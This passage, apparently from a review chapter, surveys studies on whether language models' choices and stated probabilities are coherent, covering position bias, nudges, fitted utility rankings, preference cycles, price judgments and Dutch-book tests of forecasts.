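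The reported transitivity scores would not reflect this cycle, because Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and combined the results to remove the effect of position. Suppose Y is 1 point better than X. When X comes first, X leads by 2 points, and when Y comes first, Y leads by 4. Half the difference between these leads is 1, which is Y's true lead. This is a sensible way to measure a model's preferences apart from position, but a user who asks only once gets an answer that includes the bias.

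Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. On this test, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. For example, a model that chose X over Y three times as often might choose them equally once the bad option was on the list. Both Claude models scored about 0.5, GPT-4o 0.30 and Gemma 4 only 0.12. The models most sensitive to position tended to do badly here too. (Economists call the condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is different from the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.)

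All 12 models were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula that subtracts a penalty from each portfolio's expected return. The penalty is a constant times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation. That sum is 1,000 for a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, and 436 for one with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation. Qwen 3 8B had a constant of 0.0031, which gives the two portfolios values of 6.9 and 4.6, so it should favor the riskier one. Ministral 3 8B had a constant of 0.0114, which gives −1.4 and 1.0, so it should favor the safer one. Both choices are coherent, but a payoff maximizer would choose the riskier portfolio.

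Training can change both a model's attitude to risk and its sensitivity to position, at least in a narrow task that developers can train for directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two values of the constant that measures attitude to risk, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new questions the fitted values were 0.000087 and 0.00456, which were close to the targets but missed them by more than sampling error would explain. Position bias also fell, with the models' scores on identical portfolios rising from 0.84 to at least 0.98.

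### Nudges

Labels and positions usually carry no information about the options, but a nudge, such as a default or a recommendation, can be informative, so responding to it is not always a mistake. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested 14 models on a game for which earlier researchers had collected human data. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. A table shows how many of each prize a basket contains, but the cells start hidden, and the player spends points to reveal them one at a time. A good player reveals enough cells to choose well without spending too many points.

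Cherep and colleagues tested four kinds of nudge. A default offered the basket with the most prizes in total, ignoring that some prizes are worth more than others. A suggestion recommended a random basket, either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice. Highlighting drew attention to one type of prize by making its cells cheaper to reveal. An "optimal" nudge revealed six cells at the start, three of them picked by a method designed to help people decide. Many models responded more strongly than people to defaults, suggestions and highlighting:

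| Response | People | Some of the more responsive models |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the default | 88% | GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 100% |
| Accepted a late suggestion | 25% | Many models, 42% to 77% |
| Looked first at a highlighted prize that was not the most valuable | 57% | GPT-4o, 83%; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100% |

Some responses went the other way. OpenAI's o3 Mini accepted only 7% of late suggestions, although it had accepted early ones more often than people did. This difference is hard to justify, because the timing of a random suggestion is unrelated to its quality. The strongest reasoning models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in any of these responses, but that does not make them immune to nudges, since people respond to nudges too.

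The human figures are again averages over many people, so the 88% could mean either that most people accept every default, as GPT-4o does, or that each person rejects some.

Accepting the default was often a good choice. With a default, people's average earnings rose from 161 points to 175, and nearly all the models also earned 175 to 179. A model that accepted every default did as well as a person who sometimes checked. But when the suggestions were random, people earned 171 to 174 points, while most models earned 137 to 166. Choosing a basket at random would have earned 150, so some models would have done better by choosing that way without revealing anything. An evaluation that measured only earnings with defaults would have missed this problem.

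The best models also outscored people when there was no nudge. GPT-5 averaged 167 points in the version without defaults, compared with 161 for people. With the optimal nudge, GPT-5 earned 180 points and people earned 175. The best possible strategy would earn about 184 points after the deduction for revealing cells.

How much a model reasons greatly affects its choices. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions, compared with 88% and 35% for people. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all accepted the default less often than people did. But more reasoning did not always help, as Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a less valuable highlighted prize more often at medium effort than at low effort.

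In the version with defaults, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. A company that runs thousands of such decisions a day therefore has a strong reason to choose minimal effort, the setting at which GPT-5 accepts almost every default.

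## Whether a language model's choices reveal one set of values

Gambles and budgets test whether a model is consistent about money and risk. Researchers can also ask a model to choose between outcomes with little in common, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. If a single ranking explains thousands of such choices, the model may have something like a set of values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that large language models have such rankings. They concluded that value systems emerge in models and become more coherent as models get larger.

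### Fitting a ranking to choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes and tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each model, the procedure went as follows:

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model must answer with one letter.
2. Ask ten times in each order, and record how often the model chooses each outcome.
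3. Repeat this for about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. A program picks most of the pairs, favoring outcomes that seem close in value or have appeared in few comparisons.
4. Fit a random utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for the noise around it.
5. Test the fitted utilities on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

In the fitted model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

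Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution (a bell curve) that lies below *z* standard deviations above the mean. For example, if a kayak has an average utility of 1, a coffee mug has 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), so the model should choose the kayak 76% of the time.

The fitted utilities correctly predicted which outcome GPT-4o chose more often in 92.0% of the pairs held back for testing. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to random answers, the figure was 50.3%, so the method did not find a pattern where none existed. GPT-4o also answered consistently, giving its more frequent answer to each pair 90.3% of the time on average. The average for random answers was 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

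The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and measured how often each model's preferences formed a cycle. They report that the rate falls below 1% for the largest models. However, they give GPT-4o's rate as a logarithm, −1.61, without stating the base. The rate would be about 2.5% in base ten or 20% with natural logarithms.

The higher a model scored on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, the better a single ranking tended to predict its choices (correlation 0.76). Higher-scoring models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

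In one of the most widely discussed results on what models seem to value, Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This number comes from a curve fitted to the model's choices, in which the utility of saving *N* people from a country is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. A rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 when *a* is 1, but only 0.23 when *a* is 0.1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore appear to have an extreme bias between countries even when its bias is small.

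### What a good fit can show

A score of 92% is strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers are not random. It is weaker evidence that they reflect values, because any fixed rule for ordering the descriptions would also score well. A model that always chose the alphabetically first description would score 100%. This resembles Shah's objection that some utility function fits any behavior, except that random answers would fail this test.

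Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the rankings depend on superficial features of the question. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings in seven languages, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software engineering tasks. This makes the simplest alternative explanations unlikely. For example, a model that ranked outcomes alphabetically would change its ranking when they were translated. But a model could still consistently answer such questions in a certain way without caring about the outcomes.

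The order of the options affected some answers. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always chose whichever was listed as option A. It chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Their evidence is that the fitted utilities predict new choices much better when answers are averaged over both orders, which turns a constant choice of A into a 50/50 split.

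A position bias like the one Buchanan and Foster measured would produce the same improvement, because averaging over both orders cancels it. Smaller changes in the sum would give more information, because a model that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still chose A in both orders of presentation, it would have either a position bias or a preferential gap, and the procedure would record both as indifference.

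### Strengthening one feature of an outcome

A ranking of 500 fixed descriptions might not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by varying one feature of an outcome across seven versions. For example, the versions of a recession could range in depth from the most severe to the mildest. If a model prefers a milder recession to a medium one, and the medium one to some other outcome, it should also prefer the milder recession to that outcome. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle.

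Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these "ladders" from outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' set, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a clear improvement. A hundred ladders passed this check. Ajayi and colleagues had each model compare all seven versions in each ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking each question ten times with the options in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one version to the next better one.

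On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but not every model:

| Model | Curves that pass without reasoning | Curves that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

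Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small non-reasoning model, passed on 60.0% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

A coherent model would score close to 100%, as they say it should, only if it almost never slips. Suppose a model strongly prefers every version on a ladder to the comparison statement, but picks the wrong letter at random in one answer out of 100. Each curve depends on 140 answers, so the chance that it contains no slips is 0.99¹⁴⁰, or 24%. A few curves with slips also pass, for instance if the only slip involves the worst version, which brings the model's score to about 31%. If its preference switched from the statement to the ladder between the third and fourth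 versions, it would score about 40%. A model that prefers every version would score 89% if it slipped once in 1,000 answers.

GPT-5.4 without reasoning fits this description well. When it directly compared two versions from the same ladder, it chose the better one 99.0% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its curves passed. But the calculation assumes that slips are independent, and Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers more alike. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning chose the better version about as often (98.8%), but 76.0% of its curves passed, so a single slip rate cannot explain the differences between models.

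The size of the reversals also matters. Ajayi and colleagues measured how closely each curve matched the nearest curve without reversals. The average was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. GLM-4.5 Base, a model that hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, but one of the best matches, 0.964. The researchers took its win rates from the probabilities it gave each letter, not from 20 sampled answers, so even a fall from 0.512 to 0.511 would count as a failure.

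Flat curves create the opposite problem, because a model passes if it gives the same answer for all seven versions. This can be reasonable when the comparison statement is far better or far worse than anything on the ladder, but it can also mean the model ignores the feature. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had notably flat curves. When GPT-5.4 reasoned, the share of its curves with a clear trend fell from 77.2% to 66.3%, so some of its improvement may come from flatter curves rather than a better ordering.

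Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone does not explain the failures, because it would be spread evenly across topics. When models answered without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. However, the first topic had only four ladders and the second only three, and random slips cause more failures when the options are close. The experiment shows that models give answers a perfectly consistent chooser would not, but it provides much weaker evidence on whether those answers come from an orderly ranking with some noise.

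### Several rankings in one model

If all the inconsistencies were random slips around one ranking, they should follow a pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested for this pattern in seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items for each of four questions: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

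Chawla and colleagues used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity as their test. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Any agent with a single ranking satisfies this condition, as long as the noise in its choices is independent and has the same distribution for every item. In nearly all cases, the models violated the condition more than such noise would explain. The violations remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed.

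Violating this condition does not by itself refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because they allow each outcome its own amount of noise. Suppose an agent's utilities for A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5. Under the model, the agent would choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C 58% of the time and A over C 65% of the time. The condition requires the last number to be at least 76%, so this agent violates it even though it has a single ranking.

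Unequal noise cannot produce a cycle in the majority choices, because the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

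Several consistent rankings can combine into an inconsistent one. Ramon Llull noticed this in the thirteenth century while writing about church elections, and the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, formalized it in 1785. Suppose three voters rank whom to save first from a fire:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who counts years of life left | Child | Doctor | Old woman |
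| Ben, who counts usefulness to others | Doctor | Old woman | Child |
| Cara, who counts frailty | Old woman | Child | Doctor |

Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ann and Cara prefer the child to the doctor, Ann and Ben prefer the doctor to the old woman, and Ben and Cara prefer the old woman to the child. A model that picked one of these rankings at random for each answer would show the same cycle.

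Such a mixture cannot explain every cycle. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so under any mixture of rankings, the rates for the three choices sum to at most 200%. If a model made each choice 90% of the time, the sum would be 270%, which no mixture could produce. Either something about each pair would be changing how the model compares the options, or its preferences would really be cyclic.

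Chawla and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of up to five rankings to each model's answers, allowing some answers to be random. On pairs held back for testing, the mixture predicted the models' choice rates at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for the sacrifice dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. These results are consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' 92%, which measures only how often a ranking predicts the more frequent choice. A single ranking can often predict that choice correctly but get its frequency wrong.

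The number of rankings varied greatly. Chawla and colleagues report an effective number that accounts for how common each ranking is, so two equally common rankings count as 2 and a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4. For the sacrifice dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of 1.00 and DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.89. The higher figure is uncertain because the method allowed at most five rankings and, in tests on artificial data, reliably recovered the correct ones only up to four. For jokes, Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of 3.12, so it did not have a single ranking for everything.

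Human answers to the same dilemmas had an effective number of rankings of 2.57. The most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and other high-status people. But these answers came from many people, each of whom may have had a single ranking. A model with several rankings therefore resembles a group of people more than one inconsistent person. A single answer from the model reflects one of its rankings, and the average of many answers may not match any of them.

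### When the answers are facts

Chawla and colleagues found the same kinds of inconsistency in questions about city populations and half-lives, which have correct answers and don't involve values. For example, Denver, the 19th largest city in the US, came third in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, nearly level with New York. Those two rankings had a combined weight of 41%. In the ranking with the most weight, Denver came 41st.

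DeepSeek-R1 probably has patchy knowledge of Denver that different answers draw on differently, which is no reason to conclude that it has several value systems. Chawla and colleagues accept this, and attribute multiple rankings to confusion when the questions are factual and to multiple values when they are moral. But the statistical pattern is the same in both cases, so they are interpreting it differently based only on the subject of the questions. A model might also be confused about a moral question, such as what most people would consider right.

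A single ranking can also fit a model's choices well when those choices reflect only what the model knows. If a model knew the population of every U.S. city and were asked which of two cities is larger, its answers would form a perfectly consistent ranking, and a utility function fitted to them would give New York the highest utility. That utility would measure the model's knowledge, not how much it values New York. Similarly, a model that ranks ending a disease above receiving a coffee mug may only have learned which answer people consider better. To show that a ranking represents values, researchers need evidence that it affects more than the model's answers to similar questions.

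### Two ways of asking for a price

A more modest use of fitted utilities is to represent someone else's preferences. Some software gives a language model a description of a user, asks the model what the user would pay for various products, and recommends products based on the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one set of dollar values could explain such answers. They gave six models descriptions of people choosing flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

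The models estimated the most the person would pay for a single item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay at most $400 for a morning flight and $460 for an evening flight. If the flights cost $300 and $330, she gains $100 from the morning flight and $130 from the evening one, so the evening flight would have to become $30 more expensive to make the two equally good. If the model answers the second question by saying that the evening flight would have to become $20 cheaper, its answers to the two questions imply that she prefers different flights.

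Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between answers cannot explain a persistent disagreement. The two methods differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. They clearly supported opposite choices in 2% to 13%. These conflicts resemble the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found when people priced bets and then chose between them. Ford and colleagues did not test people, however, so their results do not show whether the models are less consistent than people.

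The dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers had a typical error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. A single set of values may therefore be a usable approximation for some purposes. Five of the six models failed the statistical test in all nine groups of questions, while Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four. Qwen also had the largest errors for hotels, so its answers probably varied more between repetitions, which makes inconsistencies harder to detect.

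The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else she spends. This is reasonable for a cheap flight but less so for rent, because an expensive apartment leaves her with less money, and each remaining dollar may matter more to her. This could explain some of the disagreement about apartments without any incoherence. Passing the test would show only that a model's estimates are consistent with each other, and they could still be wrong about the person.

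### Whether a preferred outcome motivates a model

People usually try harder when success brings them something they want. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models for this effect in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas, saving 1,000 people from a particular country, and various government policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and never less than 88.9%, so the models' preferences were as orderly as those in Mazeika and colleagues' study.

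The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome went with each.

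The judges chose the entry with the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect must be small. Larger differences in utility did not help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason made no difference either, though Zhou and Ackerman tested this only for essays.

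Zhou and Ackerman found that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement, so the result cannot be explained by models already at their best or judges unable to tell the difference. When they added a plain appeal to the instructions, stressing how important the competition was and how well the model needed to do, the judges preferred the resulting work in 76.8% of comparisons. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

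However, an appeal for effort is also an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. The appeal made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average and added detail that the judges liked. A promised donation contains no such instruction. A conscientious human translator might also do equally good work whichever charity benefited, yet care a great deal about which one did. Without a comparison with people doing the same tasks, we cannot tell how unusual the models' lack of response to the reward is.

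The stated outcome did sometimes affect the models' work. When Zhou and Ackerman promised to fund something harmful, the work beat the version with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time, even after they excluded refusals. They chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. This suggests that an outcome can affect a model's work when training has linked that outcome to behavior, but that a high place in the fitted ranking is not enough.

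The result weakens the claim that a fitted utility function describes what a model is trying to achieve. The ranking could still do harm, because a model can affect people through its choices and advice without being motivated by a reward. *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026), which Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model that ranks one country's people above another's might therefore translate equally well for both, but still favor one when a user asks where to donate.

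## Whether a model's stated probabilities fit together

Researchers can check today whether a forecast about 2036 is consistent with the forecaster's other answers, even though they can't check its accuracy until 2036. These consistency tests also need fewer assumptions than tests of preferences, because the rules of probability apply to any events whose logical relations are clear.

### The largest sure profit

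By de Finetti's theorem, a set of stated probabilities either allows a Dutch book or doesn't, so a forecaster who gives rain 0.50 and no rain 0.51 fails just like one who gives both 0.90. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the size of the failure as the largest profit a trader could guarantee by buying and selling tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, priced at the model's probabilities. The trader may split the bets among many events, but they can add up to at most one ticket.

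A linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity within limits, finds the best bets:

1. List the possible outcomes, and which events happen in each.
2. For any set of bets, calculate the trader's profit in every outcome and take the lowest.
3. Find the bets that make this lowest profit as high as possible.

In symbols, the result is

max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ),

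where *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the fraction of a ticket the trader buys on it (negative for a sale). *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't.

Andrews and Sarkar asked about next-day stock returns, measured in standard deviations of the stock's previous 60 daily returns. In one unusually incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of $0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise no ticket pays, so the trader keeps about $0.011 either way.

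The profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the most that any single answer changes. In the example, raising the first two answers by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent.

The three answers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 past returns. The model may have counted the past days in each range and miscounted at least once. Incoherent answers can therefore come from a counting error as well as from conflicting beliefs.

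### Fifteen models on stock returns

The main test covered 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date. Four ranges of return can form 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session, so a model had no access to its other answers. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including 345,500 from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

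GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average sure profit of 0.002 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with 0.199. For a single event and its opposite, the first profit corresponds to giving each a probability of 0.502, and the second to giving each about 0.70. Newer models in the test, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were no more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, so newer models are not always more coherent.

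Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging its answers reduced the profit only modestly. The profit did change with the prompt. It fell when the prompt included a count of past returns in each range, and rose a lot when the prompt told the model to do the counting and then apply its own judgment. Adding a news headline about the company also raised the profit.

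Irrelevant remarks also raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. One was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." In another, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A very small shift toward 70% could have this effect. If each answer moved 5% of the way toward 0.70, coherent probabilities for the four ranges would sum to 1.09, and a trader could sell a quarter of a ticket on each for a sure profit of 0.0225.

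Questions with more logical links also produced more incoherence. Part of this is automatic, because adding questions can never lower the largest sure profit, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions each. In the linked sets, some answers had to sum to another. For example, stock B can land in any of four ranges, so the chances of each of those outcomes occurring while stock A lands in a given range must sum to the overall chance that A lands in that range. The average profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 for two days.

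### Earlier checks on forecasts

Earlier researchers tested one logical relation at a time. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to answer 380 forecasting questions in several versions. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
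|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row overstates GPT-4's inconsistency relative to the other rows. Bayes' rule requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. Fluri and colleagues scored violations by the square root of the gap between these products, so any gap above 0.04 exceeded their 0.2 threshold for a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the gap itself had to exceed 0.2. When they repeated the paraphrase test with identical wording, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

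*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten checks. It also measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. A set of answers failed a check if it allowed at least as much guaranteed profit as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those on paraphrases.

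### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Andrews and Sarkar also measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the sure profits varied by a factor of about 100. Accuracy could not vary much because next-day returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only how often they fall in each range would score about 0.205.

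The models' rankings on coherence and accuracy nevertheless correlated at 0.91. Paleka and colleagues also found a positive correlation, but it depended on the check. Consistency between conditional and joint probabilities correlated with accuracy at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Consistency between the probabilities of an event and its opposite correlated with accuracy at 0.60 and −0.36. One possible reason is that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional one, because the joint probability should then be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

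Some of this correlation may come from how the scores are calculated, because incoherence by itself adds to the squared error. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* simulates an experiment in which 35 students had forecast the 1989 World Snooker Championship. On two of the three measures of incoherence, coherence correlated with accuracy even when the simulated answers were random numbers.

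Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Coherence may therefore help researchers identify good forecasters, even if making a forecaster more coherent doesn't reliably make it more accurate.

### Separate conversations and single ones

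In most of these tests the model answers each question without seeing the others. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared this with asking all the related questions in one conversation. They looked for three kinds of Dutch book, which Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in separate conversations illustrate:

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions of one event need the same probability (extensionality) | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | A death toll in "four figures": 10% |
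| A narrower event cannot be likelier than a broader one (monotonicity) | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| An event and its opposite must sum to 1 (normalization) | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 1, 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |

Three models answered ten sets of questions for each rule. When the questions in a set were asked in separate conversations, the models broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, Gemini broke a rule in three of its 30 sets and Gemma 4 31B in one. These counts include violations of any size, so probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 for an event and its opposite would count as much as 0.35 and 0.88.

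Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. The models can evidently follow the rules of probability when acting as a single agent within one conversation, but their answers from separate conversations need not fit one set of beliefs.

Filbry and colleagues then tested how models change their probabilities as evidence arrives. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from the results of experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the formulas for each result, which together determined the correct probabilities. After one result, these were 0.967 and 0.033 for the two remaining candidates. Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but gave the correct probabilities with reasoning.

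In a harder version, nobody could work out the answer exactly by hand. Without access to code, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it could not run and gave one protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct figure was about 0.26. When it could run code, it gave 0.266. The probabilities it invented without code still summed to 1, so checking their total would not have caught the mistake.

### The same checks on people

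None of these studies of models put the same questions to a matched group of people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) come closest in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 a kind of test that psychologists had used on people, and compared the results with an earlier human experiment. The models judged 24 pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather on a random day in England.

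People's errors on such tests follow a pattern, which Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain by noise in memory. Suppose a person estimates a probability by counting remembered instances, and misreads each memory with probability *d*. If the probability without noise is *P*, the average estimate is (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*. When *d* is 0.1, this pulls estimates toward one half:

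| Event | Probability without noise | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rainy | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Cold and rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rainy but not cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold or rainy, or both | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The probabilities of "cold" and "rainy" should have the same sum as those of "cold and rainy" and "cold or rainy". In the estimates, both sums are 0.92 because the errors cancel. The probabilities of "cold" and "rainy but not cold" should add up to that of "cold or rainy", but the estimates add up to 0.76, while the estimate for "cold or rainy" is 0.66. Costello and Watts found both patterns in people's answers. Noise can also explain why people sometimes rate "cold and rainy" as more likely than "rainy". The average estimates are in the right order, but individual estimates vary enough to reverse it sometimes.

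All four language models showed a similar pattern, and the larger model in each family had smaller errors. The pattern is weak evidence that models judge probabilities the way people do because, as Zhu and Griffiths note, an agent that answered 0.5 to everything would show a similar one.

Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, departs from the human pattern. When exactly one of three possibilities must happen, the noise account predicts that people's estimates will sum to more than 1 (1.1 when *d* is 0.1). *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the model's probabilities for three such labels summed to only 0.71 on average. Learning to predict text therefore does not inevitably produce human-like errors, although Zhu and Griffiths suggested it might.

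The noise account predicts that the probabilities people give for an event and its opposite will add up to exactly 1 on average, but some human data show lower totals. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports an average total of 0.916 from an earlier study. In *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, people rated events at 0.52 on average and their negations at 0.39, which sum to 0.91. A total of 0.916 would give a trader a sure profit of 0.042 per unit staked, which is between the figures for GPT-OSS-120B (0.002) and Mistral (0.199). This comparison is very rough because the questions were different, the models' figures come from 14 linked questions instead of two, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in a group average.

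These studies include no human figures for paraphrases. The disease experiment described earlier shows that wording changes people's choices, but participants were not asked for probabilities. A fair comparison would also have to account for memory, since a person who has just put the chance of rain at 40% will probably remember that answer when asked for the chance of no rain, while a model in a new conversation cannot.

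### Why imitating text could produce incoherence

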